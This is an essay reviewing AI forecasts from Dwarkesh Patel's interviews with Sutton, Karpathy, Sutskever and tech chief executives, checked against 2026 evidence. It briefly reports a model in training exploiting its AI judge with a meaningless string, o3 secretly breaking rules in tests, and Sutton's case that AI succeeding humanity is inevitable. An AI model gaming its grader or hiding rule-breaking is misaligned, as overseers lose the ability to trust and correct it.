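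Patel was much more optimistic about what would happen once models could learn at work. Copies of one model could do different jobs and pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. In June he thought this might produce superintelligence quickly, even if algorithms stopped improving. In December he stressed that the ability to learn at work would come in stages, and that human-level learning was perhaps 5 to 10 years away. Rivals would copy each advance, so he did not expect whichever lab moved first to pull far ahead.

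### The critics' replies

Several readers thought Patel had given up too early. Daniel Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, called the problem a "Skill Issue" and said a hundred hours of tinkering was not much. Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that if a few rewritten paragraphs taught a model Patel's style, he could open every session with a collection of them. To stop a model from removing an optimisation, a programmer could explain it in a code comment. Users could also give a model millions of words of background and let it build its own tools. Mowshowitz added that companies spend years training people but had put far less effort into training an AI worker.

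This works well for a writing style, which examples can convey. It is less convincing for a job made up of many small judgements, because someone has to work out which examples matter. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra later did much worse with only its own notes than with its earlier reasoning preserved. So notes did lose something important, as Patel said, but keeping more of the context recovered it without changing the weights. Those games are, however, far shorter than six months in a job.

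Ryan Greenblatt replied below Patel's essay that reinforcement learning is not so different from the way people learn at work, which is by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He said models were worse at judging their own work and needed many more examples, but that both weaknesses were shrinking. He also doubted that learning was usually the main obstacle. In mid-2025 AI agents could not match a programmer who had three hours for a task, and he thought this was mostly because they got confused or managed their work badly. Later progress in coding agents has supported this view, since they went from tasks of an hour or two to tasks of a day or more without learning on the job as people do.

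Another reply was that AI doesn't need to learn every job if it can automate AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo gave human-like learning a 50% chance by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected automated researchers to speed up progress so much that discoveries that had seemed likely in 2032 would come in the same year that research was automated. Until then, companies could retrain a model on its recent work every week, and later every day.

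Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability, after people had been trying for most of a century. But researchers can engineer an ability they don't have, just as people who can't fly can design aircraft. Greenblatt thought AI could do the research without this ability, because developers could make up for slow learning with huge amounts of practice and then copy the result. He estimated that a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10^23 calculations, while the largest training runs would soon use 10^27, over 3,000 times as many. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress shows that models can help with research before they learn like people, but not that they can solve this particular problem.

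### The Remote Labor Index

The last reply was that AI was becoming more useful anyway. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the best ways to check this. It uses 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's written brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

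In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, mostly cheap ones that made up about 1.2% of the total value. Agents handed in corrupted files, or videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Such mistakes have little to do with not having spent months in a job. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many of the failures to agents being unable to check and correct their own work.

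| Date | Agent or model | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and those for November from Anthropic, as Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. Better software around the models accounts for part of the increase. Even so, the best score doubled about every three months, which is hard to reconcile with Patel's view that usefulness was growing only at the slow rate. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that this result alone established that the model could do previously impossible tasks.

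The index doesn't measure learning on the job, though. Mazeika and colleagues made sure each brief contained everything the agent needed, and they excluded work that involved talking to the client or belonging to a team. An agent could complete every project without improving along the way. Patel's objection also matters least for freelance projects, because they are the work a company can most easily give to a stranger.

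Epoch ran a test closer to what Patel had in mind. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The models had to find the relevant background themselves. The best two scored 65% on average in October. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of these newer models met the standard for an employee. These results fit Patel's argument, but with only 11 tasks in the October test and no long period of work, they can't show whether the models fell short because they didn't learn on the job. A direct test would keep an agent and a new employee in the same job for six months and compare how much each improved.

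### Continual learning in 2026

The classic difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network's skills share the same weights, so training it on something new can damage existing skills. Developers can prevent this by mixing in old data, but that takes a lot of computation if a model has to learn something every day.

Researchers have made practical progress with narrow systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual-learning methods on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch. Bosch introduced 25 new product configurations over time, and factory machines produce too much data to store it all and retrain from scratch. The methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. But these models only predict maintenance needs, and people decide what the models should learn, whereas Patel's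 video editor has to infer what to learn from a passing remark.

Language models still rely heavily on written instructions. A published copy of Fable 5.2's system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message, is 950,000 characters long, according to Mowshowitz. That is roughly 160,000 words of instructions, which serve the same purpose as the notes for the next student in the saxophone analogy.

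Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they argued that the world is too complex for any training programme to cover in advance, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. Sutton said that catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a method he helped develop. It regularly resets a few of a network's least-used units so that the network can go on learning. The method was designed for networks that gradually lose the ability to learn new things, and solving that problem wouldn't necessarily solve forgetting.

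## Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever on what language models lack, autumn 2025

Richard Sutton, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever all appeared on Patel's podcast between late September and late November 2025, and each thought that language models lacked something important. Karpathy thought they would deliver the agents that companies had promised after about ten years of work. Commentators often conflated such views with one another. Fortune (2025) called Karpathy's interview a sobering assessment, and Newport, in *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, wrote that Karpathy had implicitly agreed with Gary Marcus, who thinks language models will never deliver those agents.

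| Guest | What is missing | Are language models the right start? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | A goal, and learning from experience | No | No date given |
| Karpathy | Many things, including lasting memory and a better way to learn from results | Yes | About 10 years |
| Sutskever | Reliable generalisation | Only up to a point | 5–20 years |

### Sutton on goals and feedback

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that AI methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of computation. Many researchers cite the essay as a reason to scale language models, but Sutton expected these models to lose out too, because they depend on text that people wrote. Web Directions' *Richard Sutton* (2025) dates the episode to 26 September. In it, Sutton said language models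 were "starting in the wrong place". The phrase "a dead end" comes from Patel's title for the episode, and Sutton didn't use it in the conversation.

In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel began with the common view that a model must build a picture of the world to predict trillions of words about it. Sutton replied that the model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He also thought that a system without a goal isn't intelligent. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal, Sutton disagreed because the prediction doesn't change anything. The next token in the training text is the same whatever the model guesses.

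Sutton argued that without a goal, a model in a conversation cannot find out whether it said the right thing. Patel pointed out that a model can predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that a real prediction leaves room for surprise, and that a learner changes when it is surprised. Patel said that models do this when they notice a mistake halfway through a maths problem and start again. Starting again is a kind of adjustment, so Sutton overstated his case, but the model loses that adjustment when the session ends.

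Sutton's alternative is an agent that learns from a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards to act in ways that increase the rewards. It has four parts: a policy that chooses what to do, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out what situation the agent is in, and a model of the world that predicts the results of each action. The agent can check all its knowledge against what happens next, so it never has to stop learning.

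The value function lets the agent learn before it knows the final result. Suppose a chess program thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, takes a bishop and raises its estimate to 65%. The 15-point rise immediately reinforces the capture, even though the game may last another hour. Sutton helped invent this method, called temporal difference learning. In its simplest form, the signal is:

learning signal = reward received now + new estimate of future reward − old estimate

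Sutton said that a founder whose company takes ten years to pay off learns by noticing when success becomes more likely. Patel wondered whether rewards could carry enough information to teach a new employee about a company and its clients. Sutton said they didn't have to, because the agent builds its model of the world from everything it observes. Both thought no training could prepare an AI for the particular people it would work with.

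### Whether imitation can come first

Patel agreed that AI would eventually have to learn from experience, but he didn't see why it couldn't start as a language model. Imitating people gives a model a reasonable idea of how to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, and training can then reward those answers. His example was the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that these models had the goal of finding a proof, but thought mathematics was a special case. A system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by calculation, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He granted that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but said that in practice researchers had always become attached to it and lost to people with more scalable methods.

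Patel and Sutton disagreed just as sharply about how children learn. Patel thought that children learn a great deal by copying. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on Arctic hunters, who have to imitate their elders because nobody could work out alone how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal. Sutton agreed with Henrich but called imitation a thin layer on top of trial and error. He thought that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to human intelligence. A reader's comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* offers a good explanation for their misunderstanding, which is that by intelligence Patel meant science and engineering, while Sutton was thinking of infants.

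A week later Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), saying he now understood Sutton's position much better. According to Ray Data Co's summary of the same title (2025), he accepted that models waste the computing they use after release, because they learn nothing from it. But he argued that imitation is reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model predicts one token and immediately gets feedback on whether it was right. He also returned to Sutskever's comparison of internet text to fossil fuel, writing that civilisation was not wrong to use fossil fuels just because they will run out. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

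The point about short episodes is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't address Sutton's main complaint that the guess has no effect on what comes next. The Olympiad models are better evidence, because a system that had never seen human mathematics would almost never produce a correct proof by chance, so training would have nothing to reward.

Sutton's alternative has a weakness similar to the one he found in language models. Patel relayed a question from Toby Ord about MuZero, a DeepMind reinforcement learning system that had to be trained separately on each Atari game. Sutton said its designers had not been trying to build a single agent for all the games, but he added that no existing method was good at generalising, that is, at using what it had learned in one situation to act well in another. He thought that when a model did generalise well, it was because researchers had kept adjusting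 it until it did.

Despite his doubts about language models, Sutton thought it was inevitable that digital minds, or people enhanced by AI, would succeed humanity. He argued that nobody is in a position to stop it, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain power. He encouraged people to be proud of this succession. Patel accepted the argument but said he would want to know what kind of change he was getting, since the Bolshevik Revolution had also been a change.

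### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, released on 17 October, he said he had called this "the decade of agents" in response to people calling 2025 the year of agents. By an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern. He used coding agents every day and found them impressive, but he said nobody would hire one as an intern because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well and didn't remember what people told them.

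Patel asked why fixing this would take ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy answered from intuition, without a calculation. He said that he had spent about 15 years watching predictions about AI succeed or fail, and that the problems seemed solvable but difficult. "It just feels like a decade to me," he said.

Karpathy disagreed with Sutton about whether AI should learn from scratch. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It pressed keys more or less at random and succeeded so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. Similar agents worked much better once researchers built them on language models, which directly supports Patel's side of the argument with Sutton. Karpathy also doubted that animals learn from scratch. A zebra runs within minutes of being born, so evolution must have built in a great deal. He called pre-training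 a "crappy evolution", a practical way to give AI a similar head start.

Karpathy had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a simple version of ChatGPT, and coding agents had been little help. For example, he had written his own routine for synchronizing eight chips, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He concluded that they were worst at code nobody had written before. AI research largely involves writing such code, which was one reason he expected slower progress than AI 2027 describes.

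His years at Tesla also made him cautious. He had taken a nearly perfect ride in a self-driving car in about 2014, yet such cars were still rare in 2025. Like Sholto Douglas, he counted reliability in nines, and he thought each extra nine took the same amount of work. His team had added two or three in five years. At that rate, going from 90% to 99.999% reliability would take seven to ten years. Karpathy didn't make this calculation, but the result is close to his estimate of a decade. Patel objected that much of the work on cars had gone into seeing and understanding the road, and that language models already had a similar understanding of the world. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that understanding they had. He added that a bug in important software could be as serious as a crash, because it might expose the personal data of millions of people.

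Karpathy also thought models remembered too much. People forget most of what they read, so they have to look for general patterns, whereas a model can memorise a random string after seeing it once or twice. He wanted to remove most of a model's memorised facts and keep a small "cognitive core" that could reason and look things up. Models also had no equivalent of sleep, during which, he thought, the brain turns some of the day's experience into lasting knowledge.

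### One reward for many steps

Karpathy told Patel that reinforcement learning was terrible, though everything before it had been worse. In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer. Training then strengthens every step in those three attempts, including the mistakes. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt produces only a little information about what went well.

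Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out digits isn't a valid method, and it would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. But because 1/4 was right, training makes the model more likely to cross out digits next time.

Working out which steps deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem. A common version of the method compares each attempt with the average score. If three attempts out of a hundred are right, the average is 0.03, so every step in a correct attempt gets a push of +0.97 and every step in a failed attempt gets −0.03, even if it was a good step. Over many problems, crossing out digits will fail far more often than it works, so training will eventually weaken the habit. The method can work despite the noise, but it needs a great many attempts.

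Patel asked why developers don't score each step instead. Karpathy said it was hard to decide automatically how much credit a partial solution should get. Labs were using language models as judges, but a model in training learns to exploit its judge. In one case, a model's scores suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string the judge had never seen and happened to rate as correct. Developers can teach the judge to reject that string, but there are always others that will fool it. Karpathy thought a judge might be reliable for 10 or 20 rounds of training but not for 1,000.

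Karpathy said that a person who solves a problem thinks about which parts went well. He expected researchers to find a way for models to do something similar, and guessed that they would need three to five advances of this size. He thought that having a model reflect on its own work wasn't enough, because its reflections were too alike. As an example of this sameness, he said that ChatGPT had only about three jokes. He added that a model gets worse if it trains on too much of its own output.

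### Growth that stays at 2%

Karpathy also thought AI would not change the rate of economic growth. He had looked for the effect of computers and the iPhone in GDP statistics and couldn't find it, because each had spread slowly and the economy had kept growing at about 2% a year. He expected AI to spread the same way. In his view, an intelligence explosion had been under way for decades, and coding agents were a continuation of compilers and search engines.

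Patel replied that AGI would be different because it would be labour itself, like adding billions of people. He pointed out that growth had risen from about 0.2% to 2% with the Industrial Revolution, and that Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by more than 10% a year for decades. Karpathy said that computers had replaced labour too, and that Patel was assuming a sudden jump to a machine that could do everything. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Karpathy's position was indefensible and wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that it partly denied the premise of AGI.

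Mowshowitz has a point, because slow adoption explains why growth wouldn't jump in a single year but not why it would stay at 2% once AI could do most jobs. Even Tyler Cowen, who also expected AI to spread slowly, thought it would add half a percentage point to annual growth. Karpathy told Patel that he was open to being convinced. He also thought the most likely result was that people would gradually lose their understanding of AI systems, and then their control over them.

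### Sutskever on the two students

Sutskever had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company. His interview came out on 25 November, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked why models seemed smarter than their effect on the economy would suggest. Sutskever was also puzzled. He said a coding model could do very well on hard tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one. When told about the second bug, it would apologise and bring back the first.

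Sutskever thought part of the explanation was that developers want good scores when they release a model, so they create reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does almost as well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said that models were like the first student, only more so.

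This would matter less if skills carried over easily between tasks, but Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain some of that, since our ancestors needed to see and move well for millions of years. But people also quickly and reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning. The argument is suggestive, although programming may draw on much older abilities, such as language and planning. Sutskever said he had ideas about the better method but couldn't discuss them, so listeners couldn't judge the most important part of his case.

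Sutskever suggested that emotions help people learn because they act as a value function. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever thought evolution might have built in simple feelings that tell people whether they are doing well. A learner driver, for instance, can tell immediately, without an instructor, that a turn went badly.

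A good value function would also reduce the problem Karpathy described. If a model spends a thousand steps on an idea and then realises it won't work, training could discourage the choice that led there without waiting for a final answer. Patel said DeepSeek's researchers had found value functions hard to learn. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. But he thought a value function would only make training more efficient, and that poor generalisation was the more fundamental problem.

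### From scaling to research

Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, when people tried many ideas, and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But he said text was running out, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do. He expected a return to research, "just with big computers". This was a change of emphasis from Patel's earlier interview *Ilya Sutskever*, recorded when Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, which has a chapter called "New ideas are overrated".

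Sutskever argued that important ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system he helped create, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became famous only after people tested it at larger and larger scales, and that OpenAI was reported to be spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, while Sutskever's company, SSI, had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever said other companies had to divide their computing among many projects and products. He has an interest in this argument, since SSI can compete only if ideas matter more than scale.

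Sutskever estimated that AI would learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, in "5 to 20" years, or between late 2030 and 2045. Unlike Karpathy, he thought very rapid economic growth was possible once AIs that learn this well spread through the economy. He thought current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He was less sure that a million copies of himself would speed up research much, because they would all think alike.

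### Gradual release

SSI's original plan was to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything first. Sutskever still saw the appeal of this, because staying out of the market lets a company avoid difficult compromises. But over the previous year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance". He said people find it very hard to imagine powerful AI and would learn more from seeing it than from reading about it. Patel added that aeroplanes and Linux became safer because people used them and fixed what went wrong. Sutskever said that even the original plan would have involved some gradual release, and that his new view may change what SSI does.

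Sutskever's idea of superintelligence also makes a single, finished release less likely. He pictured a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, so it would still have to learn by trial and error after its release. He wanted the first such systems to care about all sentient life, which he thought might be easier than getting them to care about humans alone, because the AI would be sentient too. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this aim might not keep people in control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best aim and said that limiting the power of the strongest systems would help, though he didn't know how to do it.

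### What happened in 2026

Sutton named no result that would change his mind. His argument implies that a language model could do so if it kept learning from experience after its release and stayed ahead of agents that never learned from human text. AI's successes in mathematics in 2026 hardly affect his case, because he had already treated mathematics as a separate case. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a better test because a player has to learn by acting. The best systems built on language models can now complete them, which counts against the idea that such systems only mimic people, although their weights did not change as they played.

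Sutton has largely repeated his view since. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he said that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Khurram Javed called training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They want to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses.

Karpathy gave the clearest test, which was to watch call centres, where the work is digital and repetitive and each task is short. He expected AI to take over about 80% of the volume at first, while people handled the rest and each supervised several AIs. He would also wait a year or two to see whether companies hired people back. A lasting rise in economic growth would count against his other forecast, but one year of data can't settle that.

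Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. He wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, but agents wrote about 80% of it in December, according to *AI writes 80% of my code*. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* quotes him saying that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In February 2026 he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. Analytics Drift reported that by the time of a Sequoia event later that year, he couldn't remember when he had last corrected a model's output.

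These remarks are about programming, while Karpathy's estimate of a decade was for an agent that could do an intern's whole job. But he had doubted a fast intelligence explosion partly because agents struggled with unusual code, and that reason is now much weaker. METR's later estimate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic is also evidence against his doubt.

Sutskever's forecast would be wrong if a human-like learner arrived before late 2030, or if developers built one just by scaling up current methods. His claim that those methods will peter out is harder to test, because he didn't say how far they would get first and he thought companies could earn "stupendous revenue" even after progress stalled. Progress hasn't stalled so far, and the steep rise in Remote Labor Index scores suggests that the gap between test scores and useful work has narrowed.

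That could mean models generalise better, or developers have trained them on many more kinds of task. Inkling 2 Small excelled at the original ARC puzzles but failed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, so it looks a lot like Sutskever's first student. The leading models did well on both.

SSI gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It has also become much better funded. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total it had raised at $7 billion and said it might soon reveal its first product. Releasing a product before building superintelligence would fit the change of mind Sutskever described to Patel.

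## What the chief executives said, 2023 to 2026

SSI had nothing to sell, so Sutskever could say that current methods would peter out and not upset any customers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were all running businesses that depended on AI when they talked to Patel. Amodei gave the most precise dates, while Nadella thought AGI was the wrong thing to forecast.

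### What each of them was forecasting

In his first Dwarkesh Podcast interview, on 8 August 2023, Amodei said that in two or three years a model might seem like "a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour. He thought a deliberate slowdown for safety was the main thing that could prevent this. But he said such a model might not take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. A lab needs something that speeds up its thousand best experts, so a system slightly better than the average person may add little. Companies would also need time to work out how to use it.

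When Amodei returned in February 2026, Patel told him the forecast had been right. Patel was still unsatisfied because he had expected such a system to automate much of white-collar work, though Amodei had warned him in 2023 that it might not.

By then Amodei was forecasting "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually, can use the same software as people who work on computers, and can control equipment in the physical world. In *Dario Amodei* (Patel, 2026), he gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three. He split the remaining 10% about evenly between disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and doubts about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. The success of his 2023 forecast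 is only weak evidence for this one, since an hour's conversation is a far easier test.

In *Demis Hassabis* (Patel, 2024), Hassabis declined to give specific numbers but said he wouldn't be surprised by "AGI-like systems within the next decade". In 2010, DeepMind's founders had planned a 20-year project, and he thought they were on track, which suggests about 2030. He expected AGI to combine a large model with the kind of planning and search DeepMind had used to master Go, though he did not define the term.

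Zuckerberg doubted that AGI was a single thing. In *Mark Zuckerberg* (Patel, 2024), he described adding abilities one at a time, including memory and an understanding of emotions, and compared AI to the arrival of computers. He thought physical limits, especially energy supply, made an overnight jump to extreme intelligence unlikely.

A year later he found the argument for automating AI research "pretty compelling", but he still expected bottlenecks. His example in *Mark Zuckerberg* (Patel, 2025) was Meta's advertising team, which already had more good ideas than it could test. Each test needs hundreds of thousands or millions of users, so even a company with 3.5 billion users can run only a limited number of tests. AI would help only once its ideas were better than the best human ideas already waiting to be tested. This is a good argument about advertising, but it applies less directly to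 AI research, where experiments need chips rather than millions of users.

Nadella proposed an economic test for AI. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Satya Nadella* (2025) summarises his position as not believing in AGI but believing in 10% economic growth. At that annual rate, the world economy would double in a little over seven years. According to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella goes on Dwarkesh Patel, dismisses AGI hype* (2025), he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "benchmark hacking".

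Nadella's test, economic growth, is harder to manipulate than a test score, but it would show AGI only after companies had put it to work. If Tyler Cowen is right that institutions adapt slowly, AI could match every human expert and still fail the test. Amodei told Patel that he expected growth of 10–20% a year, which would pass. He worried that growth might reach 50% around Silicon Valley and barely change elsewhere.

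### Forecasts that have come due

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: a model seems like an educated person for an hour | August 2025 to August 2026 | Correct |
| Amodei, 2023: AI could enable large-scale biological attacks, perhaps 50-50 | 2025–26 | Hard to score |
| Hassabis, 2024: "AGI-like systems" would not be surprising | 2034 | Open |
| Zuckerberg, 2024: no gigawatt data centre "next year" | 2025 | Probably correct |
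| Nadella, 2025: 10% growth as the test of AGI | No date | Not met |
| Zuckerberg, 2025: AI writes most of the code for Meta's Llama research | Roughly April to October 2026 | Probably correct, since AI writes most code at the leading labs |
| Amodei, 2026: AI does all of today's software engineering | February 2027 to February 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, 2026: a good chance that continual learning is solved | February 2027 to February 2028 | Open |
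| Amodei, 2026: a country of geniuses, about 50% | February 2027 to February 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, 2026: AI industry revenue in the trillions of dollars | Before 2030 | Open |

Amodei had also predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel this had happened at Anthropic and at some of its customers, but that people had misunderstood what it meant. Writing 90% of the lines, he said, is much less than doing 90% of an engineer's job, which includes testing features and setting up computers. Even if AI did all of today's job, engineers might still have new work, but he expected demand for them to fall by 90% eventually.

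Patel asked where all the new software was. He cited a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. He guessed that coding models made its work 15–20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. METR's later figures for Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI help. They aren't directly comparable with his estimate, but they support his claim that the effect was growing quickly.

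### The computers Anthropic did not buy

Patel thought Amodei's spending contradicted his forecast. Anthropic had officially predicted Nobel-level AI by late 2026 or early 2027, a narrower and earlier range than Amodei gave on the podcast. Patel said that if he expected a country of geniuses, he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run it. He argued that people earn about $50 trillion a year in wages, and that if no company wanted to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies.

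Amodei answered that a company has to order data centres a year or two before it needs them. Anthropic's annual revenue had grown about tenfold each year, to roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. Another two years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion. Fivefold annual growth would still be extraordinary, but revenue would reach only $250 billion. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing a year and earned even $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

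This is a good defence of caution, because someone can think tenfold growth likely and still refuse a bet that would ruin the company if growth were merely very fast. He also pointed out that the whole industry was building on the scale Patel described. It was adding perhaps 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling that each year, which would mean about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a gigawatt, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year.

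Amodei's answer depended on a delay between inventing the geniuses and earning money from them, which he thought could last a year or two, possibly up to five. Patel found it hard to see why systems that capable would take so long to pay for themselves. Like Cowen, Amodei pointed to the time it takes to get a new drug to patients.

Patel raised a similar problem with Anthropic's financial plans. The company had told investors that it expected to become profitable in 2028, just when its technology might give it the best reason to reinvest everything. Amodei said profit depended mostly on how well a company predicted demand. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion on computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. It uses the other half to train new models and makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than predicted, the company has more computing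 left for research but loses money, and if demand is higher, it makes a larger profit but has less left for research.

He added that raising the research share from 50% to 70% would give research only 1.4 times as much computing, which would make the model slightly better. The 2028 figure was therefore a guess about sales, and he said Anthropic could even make a profit in 2026.

### Weapons, theft and deception

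Amodei's most specific warning in 2023 was about biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months going through the steps of an attack with specialists. Some of the information was easy to find online, but some was scattered across textbooks or never written down, such as how to tell why a laboratory procedure had failed. Models could occasionally supply this harder-to-find information, though they also made things up. Amodei expected a serious problem in two or three years, based on the trend across several models. He had seen other abilities appear suddenly after the chance of a correct answer had risen unnoticed from one in a million to one in a thousand.

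Patel reminded Amodei that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse that later looked laughable. Amodei, who had worked on that decision, said it had been an experiment in being careful and that the evidence was now much stronger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. That fits his timetable, but the precaution doesn't show that anyone could have carried out an attack.

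Patel also asked whether a foreign government could steal the models. If a state made stealing Anthropic's weights its top priority, Amodei said, "They would succeed." Six months later, Hassabis told Patel that Google's defences were probably the best of any company and that he felt "pretty good" about them. Within three months, DeepMind published a safety framework in which it rated its own security at level zero, the rating Leopold Aschenbrenner later complained about. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the best corporate security may still be far too weak to stop a state, but Hassabis's answer sounded much more reassuring than the framework.

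Amodei discussed the risk of losing control of AI but refused to say how likely alignment was to prove easy, hard or impossible. He compared alignment to juggling, where a person who can manage three balls has to practise before trying five, and didn't think of it as a puzzle that someone would one day solve. He hoped interpretability would work like an X-ray, revealing whether a model's plans differed from its statements. He said developers should never train a model to look good on the X-ray, because the X-ray would then stop being an independent check.

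Hassabis said that if a model did something its developers had explicitly forbidden and then lied about it, "you would ideally pause" and find out why. OpenAI's o3 later secretly broke rules in tests, which is close to what he described. But he gave no threshold, and by saying "ideally" he did not commit DeepMind to pausing.

Patel asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would publish a responsible scaling policy, as its rivals had. Hassabis said it would publish something that year, and DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

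### When Meta would stop releasing its models

Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama models and run them on their own computers. Hassabis said he had not heard a convincing explanation of how to stop criminals or hostile states from misusing models released this way. Patel raised much the same problem with Zuckerberg in April 2024.

Zuckerberg said he had never promised to release everything, and that Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed in some fundamental way and releasing it seemed irresponsible. When Patel asked what such a change might be, Zuckerberg said it depended less on how a model misbehaved than on whether Meta could prevent the harm. Patel pointed out that anyone with the weights can remove the safety training. Zuckerberg agreed, but said he worried more about one untrustworthy government or company having much stronger AI than everyone else. He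 argued that someone who knew about next year's security flaws today could break into almost any computer system, and that releasing strong AI widely would help everyone find and fix those flaws. When Patel asked whether the same was true of biological weapons, Zuckerberg said he didn't know.

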